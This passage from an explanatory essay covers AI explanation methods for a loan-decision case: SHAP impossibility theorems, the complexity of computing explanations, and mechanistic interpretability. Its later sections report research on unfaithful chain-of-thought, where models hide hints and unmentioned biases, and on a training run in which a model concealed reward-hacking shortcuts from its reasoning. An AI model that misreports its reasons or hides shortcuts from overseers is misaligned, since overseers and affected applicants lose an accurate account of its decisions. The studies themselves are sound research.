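*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) had already shown that SHAP can fail to answer such practical questions. Its main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for a reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

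Suppose someone uses the SHAP value of the applicant's debts to guess whether more debt would raise or lower her score. The theorem implies that if their method is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time when the score rises, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 20% of the time when the score falls. They could get the same guarantees by ignoring the SHAP value and randomly guessing "rises" 80% of the time.

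If the network uses only one fact, the applicant's debt, her SHAP value is her score minus the average, or 0.794 − 0.3 = 0.494, whether a little more debt would raise or lower her score. Changing the scores of people with very different debts can change her SHAP value, even if the scores for debts near hers stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is also possible with many facts, as long as the network could be one of a moderately rich set of functions. For small enough changes, gradients do correctly show whether a score would rise or fall.

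This is a worst-case result, but the paper also covers a very simple family of functions, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. Under certain conditions, a complete and linear feature score at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

They then tested real networks. They trained ten small networks on each of five data tables, including one about credit applications, and also tested networks on three image sets. For 20 cases per network, they varied individual features by up to 10% of their range and recorded which direction raised the output and whether the output changed much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these results little better than random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images, and nobody could have known in advance when they would work.

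These results seem to conflict with Selbæk and Hammer's finding that SHAP was the best of the methods they tested, but the two studies used SHAP differently. Selbæk and Hammer combined many explanations into curves, which show whether a feature's contribution rises or falls as its value changes. Bilodeau and colleagues used one explanation at a time. A single SHAP value, which is all the applicant has for each feature, is like one point on such a curve and does not show its direction.

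### Explanations that are hard to compute

Computer scientists have also proved that exact explanations can take far too long to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that computing SHAP values is "#P-hard" even for logistic regression, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logical puzzle. With every known method, the running time can explode as the number of facts grows. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves the same for a very simple neural network with a single hidden layer, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends these results to more versions of SHAP, including interventional SHAP.

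It is also hard to find the smallest set of facts that would have to change for a different decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that efficient methods exist for decision trees, but that the problem is NP-hard for neural networks, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

Another type of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. In the two-fact example, low income and high debts are each a sufficient reason for refusal. The bank could truthfully give either as the reason, even though correcting it alone would not help the applicant. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a network with one neuron, hard for decision trees, and harder still for networks with several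 layers. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) also found that some explanations are hard to compute for models made of rules that anyone can read.

Bassan and colleagues proved that, in general, no efficient method can guarantee an explanation of a single decision whose size is within a fixed factor of the smallest, however large that factor is. Small explanations of a model's overall behaviour are easier to find. On a fixed set of data, efficient methods can find ones close to the smallest, even for neural networks.

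These theorems hardly affect the bank in our example, because they are about what happens as the number of facts grows. With twenty facts, there are 1,048,576 sets S. If the bank fills in the missing facts from 100 other people, it has to run its network about 105 million times, which should take minutes on an ordinary computer. With 100 facts, there would be about 10³⁰ sets, and the bank would have to estimate the SHAP values from a sample. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes how to calculate limits within which the exact values must lie.

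### What makes an explanation informative

Günther and colleagues also prove that some explanations are informative under certain conditions. Gradients are informative if the network's slope is limited and can change only gradually. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points. A weak counterfactual is informative if the network's output cannot change faster than a known rate and the explanation includes the score at the new point.

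If the network as a whole is not so simple, the bank can instead describe how it behaves for inputs close to the applicant's. Suppose the bank tells her that the gradient for her debts is 0.02 per $1,000, and that this gradient changes by at most 0.001 for each $1,000 she pays off, up to $10,000. Paying off $10,000 would then lower her score by 0.2, give or take 0.05, to between 0.544 and 0.644, so she would know that this would not be enough. She could not have concluded this from the gradient alone.

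Explanations that cover a whole region can be informative even for very complex functions. A strong counterfactual is one example, because it guarantees that the network would refuse every application closer to the applicant's than the one it describes. Another is an "anchor", a rule such as "income below $20,000 and debts above $15,000" that leads to the same decision for most people who fit it. An anchor with no exceptions is informative for decision trees of any depth, but one that is only 99% accurate is not, because a complicated enough tree can give any decisions to the n random people and still give the anchor's decision to 99% of everyone who fits the rule.

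*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) tries to combine the convenience of linear formulas with a guarantee for each input, instead of only on average. A bank could also choose a simpler model in the first place.

### How far the theorems apply to real networks

The negative results concern possible networks, and real networks are often simpler. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, the original models averaged 0.917 on a standard measure of how well they distinguished two outcomes, where guessing scores 0.5. Models that only added up a separate smooth effect for each feature scored 0.900. This suggests that complicated interactions between features often contribute little on such data. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that such simplicity is why gradients did better on their tabular data than on their images.

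The theorems' assumptions also do not fit a loan network exactly. The argument against SHAP assumes that people almost never share an exact value, but many borrowers have missed exactly two payments. And a network with 3,550 weights of limited size cannot bend arbitrarily sharply, so an explanation of it could be informative in the formal sense. The limit on its sharpness may be very loose, however, and the explanation could still be nearly useless. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their theory establishes only whether an explanation contains any information, and does not yet measure how much.

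The problem that the theorems describe also occurs in practice. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues on ordinary trained networks, SHAP failed to show which way to change a feature. The bank should therefore check whether its network is simple enough for an explanation to be useful.

The theorems limit only what someone can infer from an explanation alone, so the bank can still learn more by running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the network enough times to answer it. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change noticeably affects the output, with no false alarms. This result assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

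The bank could test 100 values of each of the applicant's twenty facts, changing one fact at a time, in 2,000 runs of its network. Testing every combination of those values for every pair of facts would take 1.9 million runs. The network is so small that both tests should take seconds. In the two-fact example, the first test would show that no single change is enough for approval, and the second would find the pair of changes that is. Testing every combination of all twenty facts would take 10⁴⁰ runs, so the bank could not use this method to rule out every other route to approval.

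The applicant cannot run these tests herself, because she has only the explanation the bank gives her. The results would also hold only for the current network. If the bank retrained it before she applied again, she might make exactly the changes the bank described and still not get the loan.

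## Reading the mechanism inside a trained network

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations describe how the refused applicant's score depends on her facts, but not how the network computes it. Two networks could match on every possible applicant's score, and therefore produce the same SHAP values, while computing it differently. Mechanistic explanations describe the steps of the computation. Researchers have worked out nearly all of these steps for a few tiny networks and some of them for large language models.

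### Features, circuits and interventions

A mechanistic explanation first identifies features, which here means patterns of activity inside the network rather than facts about the applicant. In the bank's network, for example, a neuron might be active for people with large debts relative to their income. The explanation then describes how earlier features raise or lower later ones. A circuit is a connected group of features that together produce some behaviour.

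A description like this can sound convincing and still be wrong. A neuron might be active whenever debts are high even though no later neuron uses its output. Researchers therefore test the description by intervening on the network. The proposed circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when they switch off everything else, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they switch off only the circuit. They can also give a feature the value it has for another input and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. "Switching off" usually means setting the activity to zero or to its average, and this choice can affect the result.

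### A network that adds by rotating

Perhaps the best-understood trained network does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7, because the count returns to 0 after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on such sums and worked out how the networks computed the answers. Their main example is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

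Nobody programmed the method that the network uses:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For the number a, the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles of the two numbers using trigonometric identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
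3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
4. It does this for five frequencies at once (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results, and gives the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. For 100 + 20, the right answer, 7, scores 1 at every frequency, but at k = 14 the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 7 gets a total of 5 and 15 gets about 1.4.

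Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights and then tested whether the network depends on them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. When the researchers deleted the parts of the neurons' activity that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing.

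This network has about 227,000 weights, over 60 times as many as the bank's, yet a few lines of trigonometry describe nearly everything it does. Whether people can understand a network therefore depends on whether its behaviour has a short description, as well as on its size. Mathematicians already knew such a description for modular addition, but nobody has a formula that predicts which borrowers will default.

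### Watching the method form

The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the data, it quickly learned to answer those too. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the trigonometric method develops. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are missing, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. The two measures divide training into three phases:

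| Passes through the data | Phase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses stayed flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Clean-up | The weights shrank sharply and the loss on new pairs suddenly dropped |

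Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, appears to be the main cause. Memorising the pairs takes larger weights than the trigonometric method, so weight decay favoured the latter once both gave the right answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to generalise.

This analysis explains why the weights changed, which seemed impossible to do for the bank's network. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the weights moved because training was replacing memorised answers with a general method, even though the network's accuracy hardly changed. But this explanation was available only after training, because both measures require the frequencies that the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the improvement would happen, and they note that the analysis took a lot of manual work even though the task was very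 simple.

### Sparse autoencoders

Larger networks posed a problem because many of their neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. If this explanation is right, researchers have to find the combinations before they can identify any circuits.

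A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It takes the activity x of a layer, which is a list of numbers, and approximates it as a sum of patterns:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, and aᵢ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the patterns to minimise |x − x̂|² + λΣᵢaᵢ, with no aᵢ below zero. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. The autoencoder may have far more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active for any one input. To name a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o got its name this way.

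The names given to features can be misleading. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text apparently unrelated to religion. Simpler methods generally did at least as well as features on practical tasks such as detecting lies. Sparse autoencoders can even score well on common measures when applied to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. An expert who relies on a sparse autoencoder in court should therefore show that it gives different results for an untrained network.

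Part of the problem is that researchers choose λ and the number of features, and different choices divide the same activity into different features. Two honest experts could therefore describe the same network differently.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to connect features into circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from 2024.

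A transformer has layers of neurons, which process information about each word, and attention layers, which move information between words. The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the neuron layers from their input, so its features can replace the neurons. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For each text, they then copied the original model's attention patterns and added "error nodes" to correct the remaining differences. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original for that text.

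An attribution graph shows how the features in this replacement affect one another. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them. The effects on a feature add up to its activity before a threshold is applied. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short text, so the software removes those with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and the share of the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes remain, and the researchers group similar ones by hand.

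Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. They tested this by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating California features taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model computed the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In another test, the model completed a rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for that word were active before the model began the line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found signs of such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

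The researchers openly report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their size shows how much is missing. The graphs show what information attention moved between words, but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later began to fill that gap.

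The replacement model may also compute its answers differently from the original. Without the corrections, the best replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for a smaller model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test texts. This test excluded texts where the original was wrong or the next word was very easy to predict. The corrections guarantee the same output but not the same mechanism. In a toy network with a known mechanism, a cross-layer transcoder can match the network's behaviour while representing a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps. Interventions on the original model, like the one with California, are therefore stronger evidence than the graph.

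### Networks trained to have fewer connections

Developers can also make networks easier to read by training them differently. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Switching off only the small circuit for a task severely damaged performance, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, but this made its description longer. They also trained "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one, which might make it possible to explain the ordinary one.

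Single weights are usually difficult to interpret because the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. Sparse training is meant to reduce this problem. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. A bank that trained a sparse network might therefore be able to say what a particular weight does, although this would not explain why training gave it that value.

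### Are single neurons readable after all?

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of language models are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

The boldest version came in October, in Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which studies the insides of networks, and had helped to popularise the cat-and-car neuron. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity the other way.

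A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is a "pole". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which Cammarata treats as natural growth from a single meaning. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

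Many reports compared the 90% with an earlier study that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. *I Can See Everything* points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. That is still a large increase, though the standard for calling a neuron interpretable has changed along with the tools.

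In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activity they examined to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions were less accurate at predicting exactly how active a neuron would be at each word, and some neurons had several unrelated meanings.

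Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of only what activates them. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the gospel author John, and in both cases it correctly makes the model more likely to write "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons could help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, though they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

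The result about outputs is less informative for a network like the bank's, whose only output is a risk. A neuron in the last layer can only raise or lower that risk, so its effect wouldn't show whether it responds to two unrelated groups of people. The bank would need to know which applicants activate it.

Readable neurons do not necessarily make a readable network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each word (or part of a word) to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person could not use an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every part had a clear name.

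Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now works at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's findings interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and worries that it will be hard to be sure of everything a neuron does. A neuron with an obvious meaning may also play an unexpected role in combination with others.

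### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, there may be no single right circuit to report, because networks can learn the same task using different circuits. This happens even with modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the transformers Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies, while a simpler type of network used every available frequency. Other researchers got qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings. The paper proposes an abstract algorithm that these circuits share, so how much they differ depends partly on the level of detail at which we describe them.

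One network can also contain several circuits that each account for the same decision. Suppose that the bank's network adds up the contributions of the fifty neurons in its last layer and converts the total t into a risk using the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The applicant's risk of 0.794 then corresponds to a total of 1.35, and the bank refuses anyone whose total is above 0. Say that three neurons contribute 0.9 each, and everything else contributes −1.35:

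- Neuron A responds to debts that are large compared with income.
- Neuron B responds to missed payments.
- Neuron C responds to people from certain districts who have short credit histories.

Any two of these neurons are enough for a refusal, since 1.8 − 1.35 = 0.45. The bank's expert could therefore present A and B as the circuit behind the refusal, while the applicant's expert could present A and C. Both circuits are the same size, and both would pass a test of sufficiency. If an expert switched off one neuron at a time, the applicant would still be refused each time, which might suggest that none of the neurons mattered.

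The experts could avoid this by reporting all three contributions. That is easy with three neurons, but a large model may have thousands of overlapping circuits, and any summary has to leave most of them out. A court should therefore ask whether other circuits explain the decision equally well, and what those circuits contain.

### Finding the smallest circuit

If an expert reports a larger circuit than necessary, it may include parts that made no difference, but finding the smallest circuit can take far too long. For example, a very simple network might refuse any applicant who activates at least one of its neurons, with each neuron responding to a certain group of applicants. Finding the fewest neurons that account for all the refusals means finding the fewest groups that together include everyone who was refused. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, like finding the smallest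 set of facts that would change a decision. Finding the smallest circuit in general is at least as hard, because it includes this case.

The bank's network has 100 neurons before its output, so an expert cannot try all of the about 10³⁰ possible combinations. But the expert can often find a fairly small circuit by removing neurons one at a time and keeping only those whose removal matters. For set cover, repeatedly choosing the neuron that accounts for the most refusals not yet accounted for also gets reasonably close to the minimum. The expert could then truthfully say that the circuit is sufficient, but usually not that it is the smallest.

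### Is full understanding a realistic aim?

Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever fully understand a large network. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in October 2024 that he did not expect it, for fundamental reasons, though he thought researchers could find some interesting clues (quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*).

Dean W. Ball set out a more detailed case the same year in *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He compares neural networks to markets, which develop an order that nobody designed. He also draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the quickest way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. Training selects whatever works, whether or not it has a shorter description. Ball quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who suggested that most features may be too rare for researchers to find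 and compared them to dark matter.

Cammarata is much more hopeful. He compares the task to a crossword, in which each answer makes the others easier, and thinks AI agents could run the necessary experiments on a vast scale. Larger models may help, because their neurons tend to have narrower meanings. Ball took this seriously enough to return to the subject in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, but he still thinks the field is very far from its goal and acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong.

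Irreducibility is possible, but nobody has shown that it applies to the networks people use. The modular addition network came from the same kind of blind search, and it has a very short description. But one success on a mathematical task is weak evidence about networks that have learned millions of facts and exceptions. Rare features seem to me the harder problem for Cammarata, since naming 97% of neurons would not show that the other 3% are harmless.

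A court needs to know only what produced one decision and how much of that decision remains unexplained. This is much easier than understanding the whole network, especially when the network has only 100 neurons before its output.

### What a mechanism would add to the loan case

A local explanation might list the applicant's debts, missed payments, district and credit history, with a number for each. SHAP would divide the effect of neuron C between her district and her credit history, and each might look like an ordinary factor. Reading the mechanism would show that the network combines them. If most people who activate neuron C were born abroad, the network may have learned a substitute for birthplace, even if the bank never recorded where applicants were born.

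To establish this, an expert would first have to show what the neuron responds to, using many applicants besides this one. Looking only at the applicants who activate it most strongly is not enough, because several descriptions may fit them equally well, as with the cat-and-car neuron. The expert should write down one description and use it to predict the neuron's activity for new applicants. These should include people for whom the alternative descriptions predict different activity, such as locally born people with short credit histories in the same districts.

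The expert would then have to account for the total of 1.35, including the −1.35 from the other 47 neurons and the constant. Some of those neurons may have large effects that cancel out. If the expert can interpret only part of the total, the report should list the rest as unexplained, much like the error nodes in an attribution graph.

Finally, the expert would have to alter the network and compare the results with the predictions. Samuel Marks and colleagues repaired a classifier in this way, as *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* recounts. They found features related to gender that the classifier had wrongly learned to rely on, and held those features at their average values. The bank's engineers could do something similar with neuron C and then rescore every past applicant, some of whom might now be approved. If the engineers set the neuron to zero, the refused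 applicant's total would fall to 0.45 and her risk to 0.61, so the bank would still refuse her.

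## What a language model says about its own reasons

An expert needs hours or days to interpret a mechanism inside a neural network, so a bank is unlikely to do this for every applicant it refuses. A language model can write out its reasons in seconds, which makes them the easiest explanation to give applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that language models with openly available weights are rapidly coming into use in hiring, and a bank could likewise use one to screen loan applications.

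The bank's small network outputs only a number, so it cannot explain its score in words. The bank could give a language model the twenty facts about the applicant and her score of 0.794 and have it write her a letter, but that model would have no information about how the network computed the score. The bank could instead replace the network with a language model that reads her application, decides, and explains the decision.

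### Before and after the decision

A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and each word depends on the text so far. Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the decision because the model takes it as input when it writes the answer. A justification the model writes after the decision cannot have affected it, though it may still be accurate.

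Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of a model explaining its own reasoning inaccurately. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. Attribution graphs showed that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path found its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, say, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

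Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of adding. If so, the model was not concealing its method. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of letters from banks could explain its loan refusals the way loan officers do, regardless of what led it to refuse.

Models can also justify decisions they did not make. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models scenarios about credit, hiring, medicine and law that already stated the decision, and asked only for an explanation. Veldanda then asked them to explain the opposite decision in the same scenarios. The models produced explanations for all but four of the 400 pairs of prompts, and those four failed for technical reasons. If a model writes a fluent letter explaining why a bank refused a loan, the letter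 is therefore very weak evidence of the bank's actual reasons.

### Planting a hint

The usual test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to ask it the same question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

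Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 openly available models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints in the text led to 10,276 switches. Another language model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning relied openly on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and had little to do with the models' size. It also depended on the hint:

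| What the hint said about the wrong answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young also tried a method that counted any reasoning with certain keywords, such as a reference to what the professor believes, as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The reasoning apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often presented the answer as the model's own conclusion.

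The wording of the hints also affects the measured faithfulness rate. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. A bank that advertises a model as "90% faithful" is therefore reporting the result of one particular test.

The professor hint most resembles something that could happen in a bank. If a branch manager added a note to the applicant's file recommending refusal, the model might follow the note but give only financial reasons. The applicant would then never learn that the manager's opinion had decided her case.

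The applicant would also probably receive only the final text, not the model's reasoning. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords related to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, which may be too strong, because the instructions asked the models to select one answer, not to list what had influenced them, and a short reply would naturally leave the hint out. Even so, a short letter to an applicant could leave out just as much.

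### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,500 artificial loan applications, as well as on hiring and university admissions. Their software proposed factors that might affect decisions, then made two versions of each application that differed in only one factor. It reported a factor if changing it shifted the approval rate by a statistically significant amount and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

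In one example, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other without citing religion in either decision. It called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it refused, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

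Five of the seven models favoured women by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points without citing gender. Three favoured applicants with better English by 2 to 5 points, which would matter to an applicant born abroad. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that their software may sometimes have changed more than the intended factor, and that some unmentioned factors may be legitimate. They checked the method by secretly instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants. The method detected 85% of these instructions and got the direction right each time.

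The effects can be larger in more realistic settings. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found differences of up to 12% in interview rates between groups when details such as a description of the company were added. Simple instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work in plainer tests but did not work in these. The models could infer a candidate's background from clues such as the college they attended, and their written reasoning did not show the resulting bias.

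A single refusal letter citing high debts can't show whether the applicant's place of birth affected the decision, since high debts are an ordinary reason to refuse a loan. Her expert would have to run her application many times, both as written and with only her place of birth changed, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. If the model refused her in 180 of 200 runs with her real place of birth and in 110 of 200 with a local one, her place of birth would be part of the explanation, even if the letter cited only her debts.

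### Do different groups get different reasons?

A bank could treat two groups equally in its decisions and still give one of them worse explanations. Veldanda tested for this by changing only the name or description of the person in each scenario and comparing the two explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and the number of distinct reasons. Veldanda found statistically significant disparities on all eight.

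That headline result is weaker than it sounds because Veldanda used the absolute size of each difference, which cannot be negative, so any variation between the two texts counts as a disparity. A fair test would also have compared pairs of names from the same group, to show how much the explanations vary when the group stays the same.

The directional differences are more informative and mostly small. Explanations for racial minorities were on average 2.2 words shorter than those for white people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and contained 1.25 more reasons. Muslims got 1.55 fewer reasons than Christians, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. Of the 25 directional differences that Veldanda reports, four were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

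The study gives better grounds for concern about individual models. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another in the same situation. Telling it to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision in equal detail, did not significantly reduce the differences in length. A bank could check for such differences by comparing the letters it sends to similar applicants, and a fixed template would remove most of them.

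### Training a model to give acceptable reasons

United States law requires lenders to give their true reasons, and some true reasons would be evidence of discrimination. A bank might therefore be tempted to penalize its model during training whenever the model's reasoning mentions, say, an applicant's religion. The model could then learn either to stop using religion or to keep using it without mentioning it, since both avoid the penalty equally well.

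Google saw something like this happen by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

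Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on the reasoning very probably caused the drop. The run with that pressure was small and did not contribute to any product, and the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the shortcuts at the end. A longer run or stronger pressure might have had a larger effect.

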